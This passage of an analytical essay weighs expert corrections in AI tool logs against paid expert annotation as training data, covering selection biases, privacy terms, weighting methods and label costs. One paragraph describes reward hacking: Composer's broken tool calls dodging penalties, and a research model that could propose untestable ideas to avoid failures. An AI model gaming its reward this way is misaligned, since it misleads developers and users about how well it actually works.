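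Now suppose she accepts it. She orders modified cells, waits six weeks for them, grows them, finds that the first batch is contaminated, and starts again. After five months, she finds that the cells are no more resistant than before. She records the result in her laboratory notebook and moves on to another question, but the tool's log still contains only her acceptance.

Cost is as much of an obstacle as the delay. A programmer can rerun a test for almost nothing, so every suggestion is worth testing. The biologist can afford to test only a few, and she chooses the ones she already believes in, so the log has test results only for those.

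Suppose the tool proposes 100 hypotheses, 10 of which are true. The biologist is good at spotting promising ideas, so 3 of the 10 she tests are true. She rejects the other 90, including 7 of the 10 true hypotheses. A model that learns from her rejections will be less likely to propose the ideas that a research tool should find, even though the rejections are excellent training data when judged by accuracy, with 83 of the 90 (92%) correct.

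A negative result is also hard to interpret. The hypothesis may be false, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been mislabeled. Researchers are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, so a developer who searches the literature for outcomes will miss many of the failures.

Searching the literature can still catch some mistakes, as it did in FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam. If a biologist rejects an idea that published work supports, a similar search could flag the rejection for a second look. It would help least with new hypotheses, which are what a research tool is meant for.

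Developers can ask scientists to judge ideas before anyone tests them, as Goel and colleagues did with research plans. Such ratings are quick and can uncover a missing control group or an impossible measurement. They can't show that a plan would have produced the result it promised, so a model trained on them learns to write plans that experts find convincing. This training still has some value, because plans that experts find unconvincing usually have real faults.

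A tool might also record signals that fall between a rating and a result, such as whether the biologist saved a hypothesis, ordered the cells or scheduled the experiment. Each step takes more effort than a click, so it is better evidence that she took the idea seriously. But she takes all of these steps before anyone knows the experiment's result, so they resemble an accepted code suggestion more than code that has survived.

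Composer's reward hacks suggest a further danger if a developer connects a research tool to laboratory results. Suppose a successful experiment earns a reward, a failed one earns a penalty and an untested idea earns nothing. A model that is likely to be wrong then does better by proposing something nobody can test, such as a vague mechanism or an experiment that would take ten years. Composer's broken tool calls avoided a penalty in the same way. Cursor could fix that by counting them as failures, because a broken call is always a fault. But an untested hypothesis may be an excellent idea that the laboratory couldn't afford to test, so counting it as a failure would punish good ideas along with evasive ones.

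Some scientific work avoids most of these problems. A program can check a formal mathematical proof, and a chemist who corrects the code in a data analysis can see within minutes whether it runs. That correction is much like any other in software. But rerunning the code won't show whether the analysis answers the chemist's question.

### Delay, volume, visibility and credit

The table compares the usual conditions in four fields. Each contains exceptions.

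| | Software | Medicine | Law | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a useful outcome | Seconds to hours, but months for hidden faults | Hours to years | Days for an opponent's reply, years for a dispute | Weeks to years |
| Volume | Very high, with cheap repeated tests | High for notes, lower for clear outcomes | Many documents, few tested in court | Few experiments for each idea |
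| Where the outcome appears | Usually in the project the tool is editing | Partly in the same patient record | In letters, court files and private settlements | In notebooks, instruments and papers, or nowhere |
| Other causes of the outcome | Other changes to the code | The illness and the other treatments | The facts, the opponent and the judge | Materials, technique and chance |

The improvement in Composer's persistent edits was so small that only a large test could detect it reliably. If 80% of edits persisted before and each edit were independent, a standard test would need about 7,300 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative rise of 2.28%. A tool with millions of users can collect that many quickly, while a laboratory that runs 50 experiments a year would need 146 years to fill one group.

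Research developers would therefore have to look for much larger effects, or pool results from many laboratories that use different materials and record their results differently.

Even in software, it is hard to identify which steps caused a failure when tasks are long. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before the user sees the result, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which call went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point and recalculates the model's output probabilities with the reminder in view. It then trains the model, without the reminder, to move towards those probabilities at that step.

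An expert's written correction could serve as the reminder. The biologist might say that the third step of a proposed experiment lacks a control, and the developer could use her comment to change how the model plans that step without waiting five months for a result. Cursor doesn't say that its own hints come from users. The method also assumes the hint is correct, so it solves the problem of locating a mistake but doesn't test whether the expert was right.

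Some corrections in medicine are closer to those in software, and others are closer to those in science. If a doctor adds a follow-up blood test to the discharge summary, the record may show within days that the laboratory did it and what it found. An abnormal result suggests that the test was worth doing. The decision to stop the blood thinner is much harder to check. A patient who has no clot in the next month might have had none on the drug either, and one who has a clot may go to another hospital, whose records the first can't see. Nagar and colleagues left out patients who died or returned within two years, but this requires a two-year wait and still can't show which decision made the difference.

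Hospitals have faster signals, such as when a pharmacist queries a dose or an insurer refuses a claim. The pharmacist's query gives a second expert's opinion on the dose itself before the patient takes the drug. The insurer's refusal is just as quick but mainly shows that the note did not satisfy the insurer. A developer who rewarded a model for paid claims would strengthen the billing habits described by the clinicians in Guo and colleagues' study.

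Some legal corrections are easy to confirm. If a lawyer deletes a citation because the case doesn't exist, a search of a legal database can verify that in seconds. Her change to a contract clause is harder to check. The other side may accept the clause within days, but perhaps only because it favours them. A court will rule on the wording only if the parties dispute it and don't settle, which never happens with most contracts. By then the lawyer may have left the firm, and the tool that wrote the draft will probably have been replaced. Even ten years without trouble doesn't show that a contract was well drafted, because its worst clause may never have mattered.

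## Which experts and which mistakes each source leaves out

A fault in an AI tool's draft produces a recorded correction only if an expert uses the tool for the task, the developer may train on the session, the expert notices the fault, and she repairs it inside the tool. These four conditions act as filters, and the share of faults that passes all of them is a product:

recorded share = use × permission × noticing × repair

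Each factor is a share of the faults that passed the earlier filters. Suppose doctors at several hospitals use a tool for 60% of their discharge summaries, and half of that use is at hospitals that allow training. The doctors notice 40% of the faults and use the tool to fix 75% of the ones they notice. Assuming faults are equally common everywhere, the developer receives corrections for 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 9% of the faults the tool would make if doctors used it for every summary.

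The filters keep some experts and some faults more often than others, so more data of the same kind won't correct the proportions. If the loss were random, the remaining 9% would contain each kind of fault in the right proportion, and a heavily used tool would soon collect enough of them.

### Where experts use the tool and where they repair its work

Guo and colleagues report that clinicians whose notes need complex reasoning often edit an AI scribe's drafts extensively or use the scribe only for the sections they trust. A doctor who finds that the scribe records symptoms well but plans treatment poorly may let it draft the symptoms and write the plan herself. The developer then gets her corrections to the symptoms but none to the treatment plan, where they would be most useful.

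Some doctors also decide patient by patient whether to use an AI tool. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers a network of emergency departments where 164 clinicians used the AI for some notes and not for others. Their median editing times for the two kinds of note, 19.2 and 18.4 minutes, did not differ significantly. Comparing each clinician's notes with and without the AI controls for differences between clinicians, but the patients may still differ. If the clinicians used the tool only for simple injuries, the log would contain little about its mistakes with complicated patients.

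The same problem is stronger in replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians used few of the AI drafts in live trials, and that nearly all of those needed edits before sending. The recorded edits therefore come from drafts that somebody considered worth saving.

Experts may also correct a draft outside the AI tool. *For the record* cites a comparison of AI scribes in which most products required the clinician to copy the note and paste it into the patient's record. If she corrects the note after pasting it, the scribe's maker never receives the change unless the record system sends it back. She can easily make a quick correction before copying, but she probably does a long rewrite in the software she knows best, so corrections to the worst drafts are the most likely to be missing.

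In a law firm, this filter can remove the most experienced person's corrections. A junior lawyer generates a contract with the tool, fixes a few names and exports it to a word processor, where a partner rewrites the liability clause. The tool's log includes the name corrections but not the partner's rewrite.

Even among experts who do repair drafts inside the tool, a few can supply most of the data. If the lightest and heaviest editors in the California trial by Taylor and colleagues wrote the same number of notes of equal length, the heaviest would contribute 36 times as many changed words as the lightest. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also reports a small group of clinicians who hardly edited and another who edited heavily. The developer could limit how many edits it takes from each doctor, but the limit would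 apply equally to heavy editors who are careful and those who are merely particular about style.

### Whose sessions a developer may use

The large developers generally train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user objects, and on business customers' data only if the customer agrees.

Anthropic adopted this division fairly late. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, introduced training on chats from the Free, Pro and Max plans and exempted the company's commercial products. Anthropic later moved the effective date from 28 September to 8 October. It presents this training as a choice, while Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* lists Claude among the services that train on personal conversations unless the user opts out.

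OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026, makes the same distinction. Google has separate terms for personal accounts (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 13 October 2026) and for businesses that use its Workspace office software (updated on 6 October 2026). GitHub changed its policy most recently. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on 25 March that the company would start training on data from personal Copilot accounts on 24 April.

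| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Effect of a rating or other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training if the user's setting allows it | No training by default | Can open the whole conversation to training on either kind of account |
| OpenAI | Training unless the user opts out | No training by default | API customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback |
| Google | Training while the "Keep activity" setting is on, as it is by default | No training without the customer's permission | Personal: can open the last 24 hours of chats to training, even with the setting off. Business: does not train the models behind Workspace |
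| GitHub Copilot | Training unless the user opts out | No training | Ratings are part of the data from personal accounts |

GitHub's terms are the most useful for collecting corrections because they let GitHub use suggestions that the programmer accepted or modified. But GitHub leaves out many professionals by excluding business plans and any repository that an enterprise owns. Heise's *Only with opt-out* adds that students and teachers with a free Pro plan are exempt. Employers can impose further limits. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal plans with the university's code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval.

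The effect of a thumbs-down varies by company. If a lawyer gives one to an answer in her firm's Claude account, Anthropic may store the entire conversation for up to five years and train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Her firm can prevent this by disabling the button. A thumbs-down in Workspace doesn't train the models that Workspace uses. When only rated sessions enter the data, the developer sees only those that someone felt strongly enough about to rate.

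Anthropic's privacy safeguards also remove information that would help interpret the objection. The company separates the feedback from the user's and the customer's identity, which makes it harder to confirm that a lawyer wrote it or tell how often she objects. The stored conversation leaves out raw content from connectors, which let Claude read files in services such as Google Drive. If the lawyer corrected a notice period against a contract in Drive, the developer may later see her correction without the contract. The correction then appears to rely on information the model didn't have, although the model could have got the notice period right.

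### Why hospitals, law firms and laboratories hold back

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare among the products whose data the company doesn't train on unless the customer opts in, so data from hospitals using it is left out by default. A hospital that wanted to opt in would still have to comply with health-privacy law.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital share identifiable records with a supplier that works on its behalf, if the two sign a business associate agreement. The supplier may use the records for the purposes in that agreement, chiefly to serve the hospital. Training a model for other customers generally requires either each patient's authorisation or data that no longer identifies anyone. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation likewise prohibits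 using health data without explicit consent or another specific exemption.

HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify a record. The hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and any date more precise than a year, or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small. Removing dates can remove the evidence for a correction. If a team stopped a blood thinner on the third day and restarted it on the fifth, a record without dates may not show which came last. An expert may approve a method that removes less, such as shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount. Patients with rare diseases are still easy to recognise after that, so a cautious hospital will leave their records out.

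A doctor could use a personal account and delete everything that identifies the patient. She would probably delete some clinical detail too, so some of her corrections would supply facts she had withheld from the model.

Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so a client would have to agree before its information could be used for training. A client negotiating to buy a company has little reason to agree, since it doesn't want the price in anyone's training data. Firms therefore choose business terms that keep their data out of training. The lawyers whose corrections do reach a developer are more likely to work alone or to be handling their own affairs, and the contracts they work on probably differ from a large firm's.

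Scientists face fewer legal restrictions but also have good reasons to be cautious. A biologist's correction can reveal an unpublished result, and a competitor who gets the idea from a model may publish first. In many countries, she can also lose the right to a patent if she discloses her invention before filing an application. Google advises users of its personal service not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The log will therefore contain more corrections about textbook biology than about current research, where the model has the most to learn.

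Even when a customer allows training, that permission may not cover the company that built the model. Many tools send requests to another company's model and show the resulting draft in their own software. The model's maker handles the request and the draft, but the user edits the draft afterwards in the tool. In the California trial, the scribe's vendor supplied the figures on how much each physician edited. GitHub may share its data with Microsoft, its parent company, but won't pass it to outside companies that supply models for Copilot. Some customers want the model's maker to keep even less data. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic began in November 2026 to let enterprise customers of those models keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

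A company can avoid the permission problem by training on its own employees' work. GitHub trained on interactions from Microsoft employees before it used customers' data, and it reports that programmers then accepted more suggestions in several languages. This data comes from real professional work with clear permission, but only from one software company's employees. A hospital group could do the same with its own doctors if it had the means to train a model.

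### Faults that nobody notices

Developers often treat the expert's final version as correct. Included Health, a telehealth company, built its own AI scribe to draft clinicians' notes, and more than 540 of its clinicians have used it at least once. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) compares the drafts with the notes these clinicians submitted. It treats the submitted notes as the truth because the company requires clinicians to review every draft thoroughly. Any mistake a clinician overlooks therefore counts as correct.

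Review removes many errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining errors are unlikely to be a random sample of the original ones.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found one invented passage, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five deleted the passage and the least experienced left it in. With only six physicians and one error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. If experience does help physicians catch such errors, more may go uncorrected in the many hospitals where junior doctors write most of the discharge summaries.

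The same audit found six omissions. The researchers also checked 36 notes that the six physicians had written without AI, and 21 left out the same item. The researchers conclude that most of the missing items weren't critical to safety. They may be right, but the physicians may also share a blind spot. Either way, a doctor who finds nothing missing from the AI's draft will leave no correction.

Suppose a tool makes 200 faults, of which 100 are obvious, such as a wrong name, and 100 are subtle, such as a missing follow-up test. Doctors notice and correct 80% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. The log therefore contains 80 corrections of obvious faults and 10 of subtle ones. Obvious faults are half of all the faults but 89% of the logged corrections, so a developer who trains on the log will put most of its effort into them. If the developer also uses the signed notes to test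 the model, the 110 uncorrected faults will count as correct text.

### Weighting the faults that experts rarely notice

Survey researchers face a similar problem when young people answer less often than old people, and they solve it by giving each young person's answer more weight. Applied to corrections, the method is called inverse-propensity weighting. Let pᵢ be the probability that a fault like the one behind correction i gets noticed. The estimated total number of faults is the sum over all recorded corrections:

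N̂ = Σ 1/pᵢ

A correction of an obvious fault gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a correction of a subtle one gets 1/0.1 = 10. The estimated numbers of faults are then 80 × 1.25 = 100 and 10 × 10 = 100, both correct. This works on average because a fault has a chance p of entering the log and counts 1/p times if it does, so its expected contribution is p × 1/p = 1. For training, the developer multiplies each correction's loss by its weight, so the ten subtle corrections together influence the model as much as the 80 obvious ones.

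The sums come out exactly because the example uses the average number of corrections. In practice the number varies, and the weight magnifies the variation. If n faults each have an independent chance p of being noticed, the standard deviation of the estimate is:

√( n(1 − p) / p )

The standard deviation is 5 for the 100 obvious faults, so the estimate will usually fall between 90 and 110. It is 30 for the 100 subtle ones, so an estimate of 50 or 150 would not be unusual. If doctors noticed only 1% of the subtle faults, the standard deviation would be about 100. The log would contain no corrections 37% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Two corrections would give an estimate of 200. The developer would also be training on one or two examples with a weight of 100 each, so any peculiarity in them would have a large effect on the model.

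Weighting can't recover faults that experts never notice. If p is zero, there are no corrections to weight, and the estimate stays at zero however many faults the tool makes. The developer can include the other filters (use, permission and repair) in p, but law firms that share nothing still have a p of zero. Giving more weight to solo lawyers makes up for those firms' missing corrections only in the kinds of work that solo lawyers also do.

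The method also magnifies mistaken corrections. If one of the ten subtle corrections in the log is wrong, a weight of 10 makes it count as ten. Many of the physicians' edits in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) evidently made little difference. The study used simulated consultations to test g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients and drafts notes for a physician to approve. The supervising physicians thought they had a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the passages they reviewed. An independent panel then compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, though the edits may have had a benefit too small for the study to detect.

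A developer can't work out the noticing rates from the log. Ten corrections of subtle faults could come from 100 faults noticed 10% of the time or from 20 faults noticed half the time. To find out which, somebody has to audit a random sample of drafts, including those that doctors signed unchanged, and use the full record to look for every fault. The noticing rate is the share of these faults that the doctor had corrected.

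Even with randomly selected notes, an audit will undercount faults if the auditors tend to miss the same ones as the doctors. Suppose the auditors find the 10 subtle faults that the doctors corrected and only 40 of the 90 that they missed. They will calculate a noticing rate of 10/50, or 20%, and the developer will estimate 50 subtle faults instead of 100. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a rollout in which clinicians did safety audits on a random selection of their own notes. In the California trial, physicians also rated their own drafts, and the ratings covered 356 of 7,545 notes. Such checks can reveal serious problems, but a doctor who overlooked an omission the first time may well overlook it again.

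A small audit also leaves the weights uncertain. If a random sample contains 50 subtle faults and the doctors had corrected 5 of them, the best estimate of the noticing rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Ten recorded corrections could then represent anywhere from 46 to 300 faults. A larger audit would narrow this range, but it takes more expert time and needs permission to read the records.

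Google already has people read some of its users' personal chats. The reviewers judge whether answers were inaccurate or low-quality and suggest better ones, so they may catch faults that the user missed. But Google calls them trained reviewers, not specialists, and doesn't say whether it selects the chats at random.

### How the log changes as experts get used to a tool

A measurement of how often experts notice a tool's mistakes may be wrong within months, because experts learn where the tool fails and how closely they need to check it. Both kinds of learning reduce the number of corrections without improving the model.

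An expert who keeps repairing the same bad section has a good reason to stop using the tool for it. The clinicians in Guo and colleagues' interviews describe doing this, and clinicians' limited use of drafted replies is consistent with it. This is fairly good evidence that experts stop, but it doesn't show how quickly. For example, Included Health counts clinicians who have used its scribe at least once, which doesn't show how many gave up on it. A developer could measure how quickly experts stop by checking its own log to see whether a doctor who rewrites a section three times still uses the tool for that section a fourth time.

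There is less evidence that experts check less over time. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) argues that when notes look good enough, time pressure can make review shallower, and that copying old notes forward then spreads errors to later visits. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. Measuring the effect would require following the same doctors for months and comparing their corrections with an independent count of faults. The California trial lasted two months and had no such count.

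A falling number of edits is therefore ambiguous. Suppose doctors correct 60 mistakes per 1,000 notes in January and 30 in June. A developer will naturally prefer to think that the model makes half as many mistakes, but the doctors may be noticing half as many, or they may have stopped using the tool for their most complicated patients.

Training on the log can make the ambiguity worse. Suppose it removes 90 of the 100 obvious faults in the earlier example and none of the subtle ones. The tool then makes 110 faults instead of 200, a 45% reduction. But the doctors correct only 8 obvious and 10 subtle faults, so corrections fall from 90 to 18, an 80% reduction. If the cleaner drafts also make doctors less careful, and they notice 5% of the subtle faults instead of 10%, the log contains 13 corrections. Applying the old weights to these would give an estimate of 60 faults, when there are 110.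 The audit has to be repeated after each substantial change to the model, and probably at intervals even without one.

Planting known faults would be another way to measure vigilance. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the officer spots them. A hospital could do it only if the software reliably removed each planted fault before the note entered the patient's record. Doctors who knew about the test would probably check more carefully. That would be good for patients, but the measured rate would then be higher than the rate at hospitals that don't run the test.

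### Who takes paid annotation work

Paid annotation avoids several of these filters. A doctor can write about an invented patient without breaching anyone's privacy, the developer's contract covers training on her work, and the company pays her to look for faults. But paid annotation still leaves out experts who don't want the work, don't pass the screening or can't find an available task.

Mint describes several people who took contracts with Mercor. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a 61-year-old automotive journalist, lost his job in 2024 after more than 20 years and now spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news articles. Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice, takes the work in slow months. Bianet also mentions underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Journalists chose these cases, so the cases don't show how common each group is, but people with time to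 spare are probably much more willing to take hourly work than a surgeon with a full operating list or a partner in a busy law firm.

Some kinds of knowledge may be scarce in the contractors' data, such as what a specialist hospital started doing this year or how large firms currently negotiate. A contractor who has left her profession also can't tell that a rule changed after she left. The contractors aren't necessarily worse at their jobs, and a journalist with 20 years' experience may judge an article better than a busy editor would.

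Contract terms can deter scientists from paid annotation. Laura Kittel, an academic, read Mercor's terms as granting a client free use of her existing and future papers. When she asked for a change, an AI assistant replied that the contract couldn't be amended. Mercor told Mint that the clause covers only material that workers choose to use in a project. That would make the clause much narrower, but a researcher with an unpublished discovery might still not want to sign it. Paid annotation can therefore lose some of the same scientists who avoid AI tools because of the tools' consumer terms.

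Bianet reports that AI interviews like Mercor's assess the technical depth of an answer and also treat filler words, speed and pacing as signs of how logically the candidate thinks. This favours people who speak fluently to a camera, and probably native speakers, but it is much less clear that it favours doctors who notice a missing drug. A better test would give applicants answers with known faults and count how many they find, which would also show the vendor what share of faults each contractor notices.

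Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, and Mint reports that it hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. If that rate held in 2025, between 1.5 and 3 million people would have applied. Most of them can't have been serious candidates for expert work, so the low rate is weak evidence of how well Mercor chooses between two competent physicians.

The supply of tasks also affects who stays. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria worked on a project whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. The workforce tripled, and contractors claimed new tasks within seconds. Her paid time fell from 20 hours a week to 3 hours in total over her last two weeks, and she left. Under such rules, tasks go to whoever clicks first, and a contractor who stops to check a doubtful point may lose her pay for the task. Long cases will therefore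 be rushed or left unclaimed.

### Tasks written to defeat a model

Developers often pay for tasks that their current model fails. This lets wrong answers accumulate, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam, and also changes the kinds of mistakes that the data contains.

Suppose that of every 1,000 cases in ordinary practice, 950 are routine and 50 are difficult, and that the model makes a serious mistake in 2% of the routine cases and 40% of the difficult ones. It then makes 19 serious mistakes in routine cases and 20 in difficult ones, so the two kinds of case matter about equally.

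A contractor who needs a task the model fails would have to write roughly 50 routine cases to find one, but only two or three difficult ones. If she is paid for each accepted task, she will write about rare diseases, contradictory records and misleading details. The resulting data will include almost none of the routine cases that cause half of the harm. A model can improve a great deal on the difficult tasks and still omit an antibiotic from one in 50 simple summaries.

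The contractor also has to realise that the model failed. This is easier for her than for the doctor on the ward if the model makes the mistake she designed the case to provoke, because she knows where to look. If the model avoids that mistake but makes a subtle error elsewhere, she may think it passed and reject a useful task.

The developer can instead commission a random sample of ordinary cases and pay for them whether or not the model fails, but most of the money would then buy answers the model already gets right. Usage logs collect routine cases without that expense. If the model makes a subtle mistake in 2% of routine summaries and doctors notice one in ten of those mistakes, they correct one summary in 500. At a hospital where the tool drafts 5,000 routine summaries a day, doctors would make ten corrections a day of a kind that contractors would seldom write.

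## What a usable example costs from each source

The price of a contractor's label depends mainly on her hourly pay. The developer doesn't pay for a correction that an expert makes while using an AI tool, but still has to remove private details, filter out corrections that would teach the model the wrong thing, and pay experts to check the filter. Most of that expense is the same whether there are few corrections or many.

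### What specialists earn

In September 2026, Mercor gave its average pay as $111 an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn from training AI") on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The site also quotes Mercor's chief executive, Foody, who puts the average at about $125. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* ("$1,000 an hour: why do people in these jobs fear the future?") reported about $105 that month.

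Mercor's figure has changed considerably within a year. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) reported it as $86 in January, and in November Mercor gave an average contracted rate of $90. These averages may cover different sets of jobs, so they don't show that any one doctor's pay rose by 29% and then fell by 19%.

The table compares Mercor's advertised pay ranges, as reported by Dagens PS, with the median advertised rate on each competing platform. The job board AITraining.jobs calculated these medians in *The AI Training Rate Card*.

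| Field | Mercor's advertised range, September 2026 | Lowest and highest platform medians, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 an hour | $37–180 an hour |
| Law | $60–150 | $20–141 |
| Finance | $60–180 | $18–180 |

Pay differs between platforms partly because they hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

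Some advertised rates are well above these ranges. Mercor offered psychiatrists up to $350 an hour, and Surge AI offered venture-capital partners up to $1,000, according to Al Bayan. Non-scientific expertise is also in demand. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions up to $150 an hour for poets.

People who train AI without such expertise earn far less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026, based on data from job sites. Basic labelling pays $12 to $25 an hour.

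Vendors have to pay experts enough to compete with their ordinary work. Dagens PS reports that a physician told Fast Company his hourly rate at Mercor matched his pay as a doctor. Foody claims that AI laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in describing demand as strong, but a shortage would help explain the high rates.

Actual pay can be higher or lower than the advertised rate. Mercor's *Medical Expert* job listing offers $130 to $150 an hour, plus a weekly bonus of $30 an hour for top performers. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company that promised annotators at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

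### From an hourly rate to the price of a label

The customer pays more than the expert receives. *Mercor*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra, estimates that contractors get 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. Mercor's own figures for payments and revenue imply roughly 70%.

Other vendors keep less of the customer's money. If the customer runs the project and supervises the workers, OpenTrain AI adds 10% to their pay, plus $9.95 for each new contract, so about 91% of the customer's money reaches them. If OpenTrain manages the team, it adds 20% to its costs instead, so the workers receive at most 83%.

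The price of a label follows from the wage, the time and the vendor's share:

price per label = (hourly wage × hours × number of experts) / (payout share × acceptance rate)

The payout share is the share of the customer's payment that goes to the experts. The acceptance rate is the share of finished labels that the customer keeps. The formula includes this rate because hourly contractors earn the same whether the customer keeps or discards a label.

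A realistic time is 18 minutes per judgement, the time nurse practitioners took to examine single edits in the clinical-edit study by Jeong and colleagues. Three of them judged each edit. At Mercor's September average of $111 an hour, the wages for one agreed label are 3 × 0.3 hours × $111, or about $100. If 65% of the buyer's payment goes to the experts and no work is rejected, the buyer pays $154. If the buyer rejects one label in five, each accepted label costs $192.

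This calculation uses the $111 wage as an illustration, so it doesn't show what the study paid. The wage is also the least certain input. Using Mercor's November average of $90 instead lowers the price from $154 to $125, and using the lowest and highest platform medians for medicine gives prices of $51 and $249. Lowering the payout share from 70% to 60% has a smaller effect, raising the price from $143 to $167.

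Harder judgements cost more because they take longer. The nurse practitioners needed 20 minutes per judgement to compare whole summaries, which brings the price per example to $171. The professionals who compared finished work for GDPval took over an hour per comparison, so three opinions at the same rate would cost more than $500.

Writing a new task takes longer still. If a doctor spends four hours writing a case and a rubric, and two colleagues each review it for half an hour, those five hours cost the buyer $854. That is roughly in line with market prices. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups for Epoch AI's newsletter and were told that most tasks for reinforcement learning cost between $200 and $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000.

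A task set in simulated software also needs a copy of that software. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a website and $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. If 300 tasks share a $300,000 copy, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Paid annotation can therefore have high fixed costs too, although a doctor judging a discharge summary needs little more than the patient's file.

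The buyer may also want to keep the work from competitors. Two founders of companies that sell such environments told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A developer's own usage log is normally exclusive already.

### What a free correction costs

Recording a correction costs little if the doctor makes it inside the tool. The cost of de-identification is harder to estimate. Software can do much of it, and Mercor advertises automatic masking of more than 60 categories of identifiers. But a hospital may also want an expert's opinion on the remaining risk that patients could be identified.

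Next, an AI model has to check the edits against the patient's notes and filter out the ungrounded ones. Finally, experts audit a random sample to measure how often the filter is right. If S is the number of sessions the developer may use, the cost is:

cost per usable correction = (A + f × S × e) / (S × e × u)

Here e is the share of sessions in which the expert edited the draft, and u is the share of edited sessions that yield a usable correction. f is the cost of de-identifying and filtering one edited session, and A is the cost of the audit.

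The values below are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. A developer has permission to use 100,000 sessions. Experts edited 40% of them, and 55% of the edited sessions yield a usable correction. De-identification and filtering cost $0.50 per edited session, and the audit costs $100,000.

The developer then has 40,000 edited sessions and 22,000 usable corrections. Filtering costs $20,000, which brings the total to $120,000, or about $5.50 per usable correction.

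The assumed 55% is not the result of subtracting the estimated 45% of notes with an ungrounded edit from 100%. Notes with an ungrounded edit can also contain good edits, and the rest may contain only changes of style. The true share could be much higher or lower than 55%, and it will differ between tools.

The $0.50 for filtering may be too low for patients with long records. At $15 per million tokens, the price used in Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, $0.50 covers about 33,000 tokens, and reading 100,000 tokens of notes would cost $1.50. Tripling the filtering cost would raise the cost per usable correction to only $7.27, because the audit accounts for most of the expense.

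With 1,000 sessions instead of 100,000, there are 400 edited sessions and 220 usable corrections. Filtering costs only $200, but the audit still costs $100,000, so each usable correction costs about $455.

For such a small log, it would be more sensible for a developer to have three experts check all 400 edited sessions than to buy that audit. If each check took as long as judging a single edit, this would cost $61,500, or $280 per usable correction. That is still 1.8 times the price of a paid label, because the developer pays for 400 checks and keeps only 220 corrections. Sessions with several edits would take longer to check.

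### Common tasks and rare specialties

The audit is a fixed cost because its precision depends almost entirely on sample size. At $154 per label, $100,000 buys about 650 labels. If 55% of the sampled corrections are usable, the margin of error is about four percentage points, whether the log contains 40,000 edited sessions or 4 million. After the audit, the only cost of each additional usable correction is filtering, which comes to $0.50 / 0.55 = $0.91.

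In this example, corrections become cheaper than labels at about 3,000 permitted sessions, which yield about 655 usable corrections. That number is close to the 650 labels in the audit because, if filtering is cheap, the cost of each usable correction is mostly the cost of those 650 labels divided by the number of corrections kept. A higher wage makes both the audit and buying labels instead more expensive, so the threshold hardly changes.

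A tool that drafts thousands of discharge summaries a day could pass this threshold within a day if the hospital permits training. A rare-disease clinic that sees 300 patients a year would need ten years, and by then the treatment and the tool would probably both have changed.

A large log can contain too few cases from a given specialty. The 30,000 notes that Jeong and colleagues studied came from more than 50 specialties, an average of fewer than 600 each. An audit of edits by general practitioners wouldn't show whether the filter can identify good edits by neurosurgeons, who may rely on different evidence. If every specialty needs its own audit, the cost is hard to estimate from the size of the log.

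On cost, corrections are therefore the better source for common tasks, and paid annotation is better for rare specialties. A developer that needs 200 unusual psychiatric judgements can commission exactly 200. At $350 an hour, each would cost about $485 with three psychiatrists, or $97,000 in total. This is expensive, but collecting corrections would require many suitable patients, permission from their clinics and an audit by psychiatrists at the same rate.

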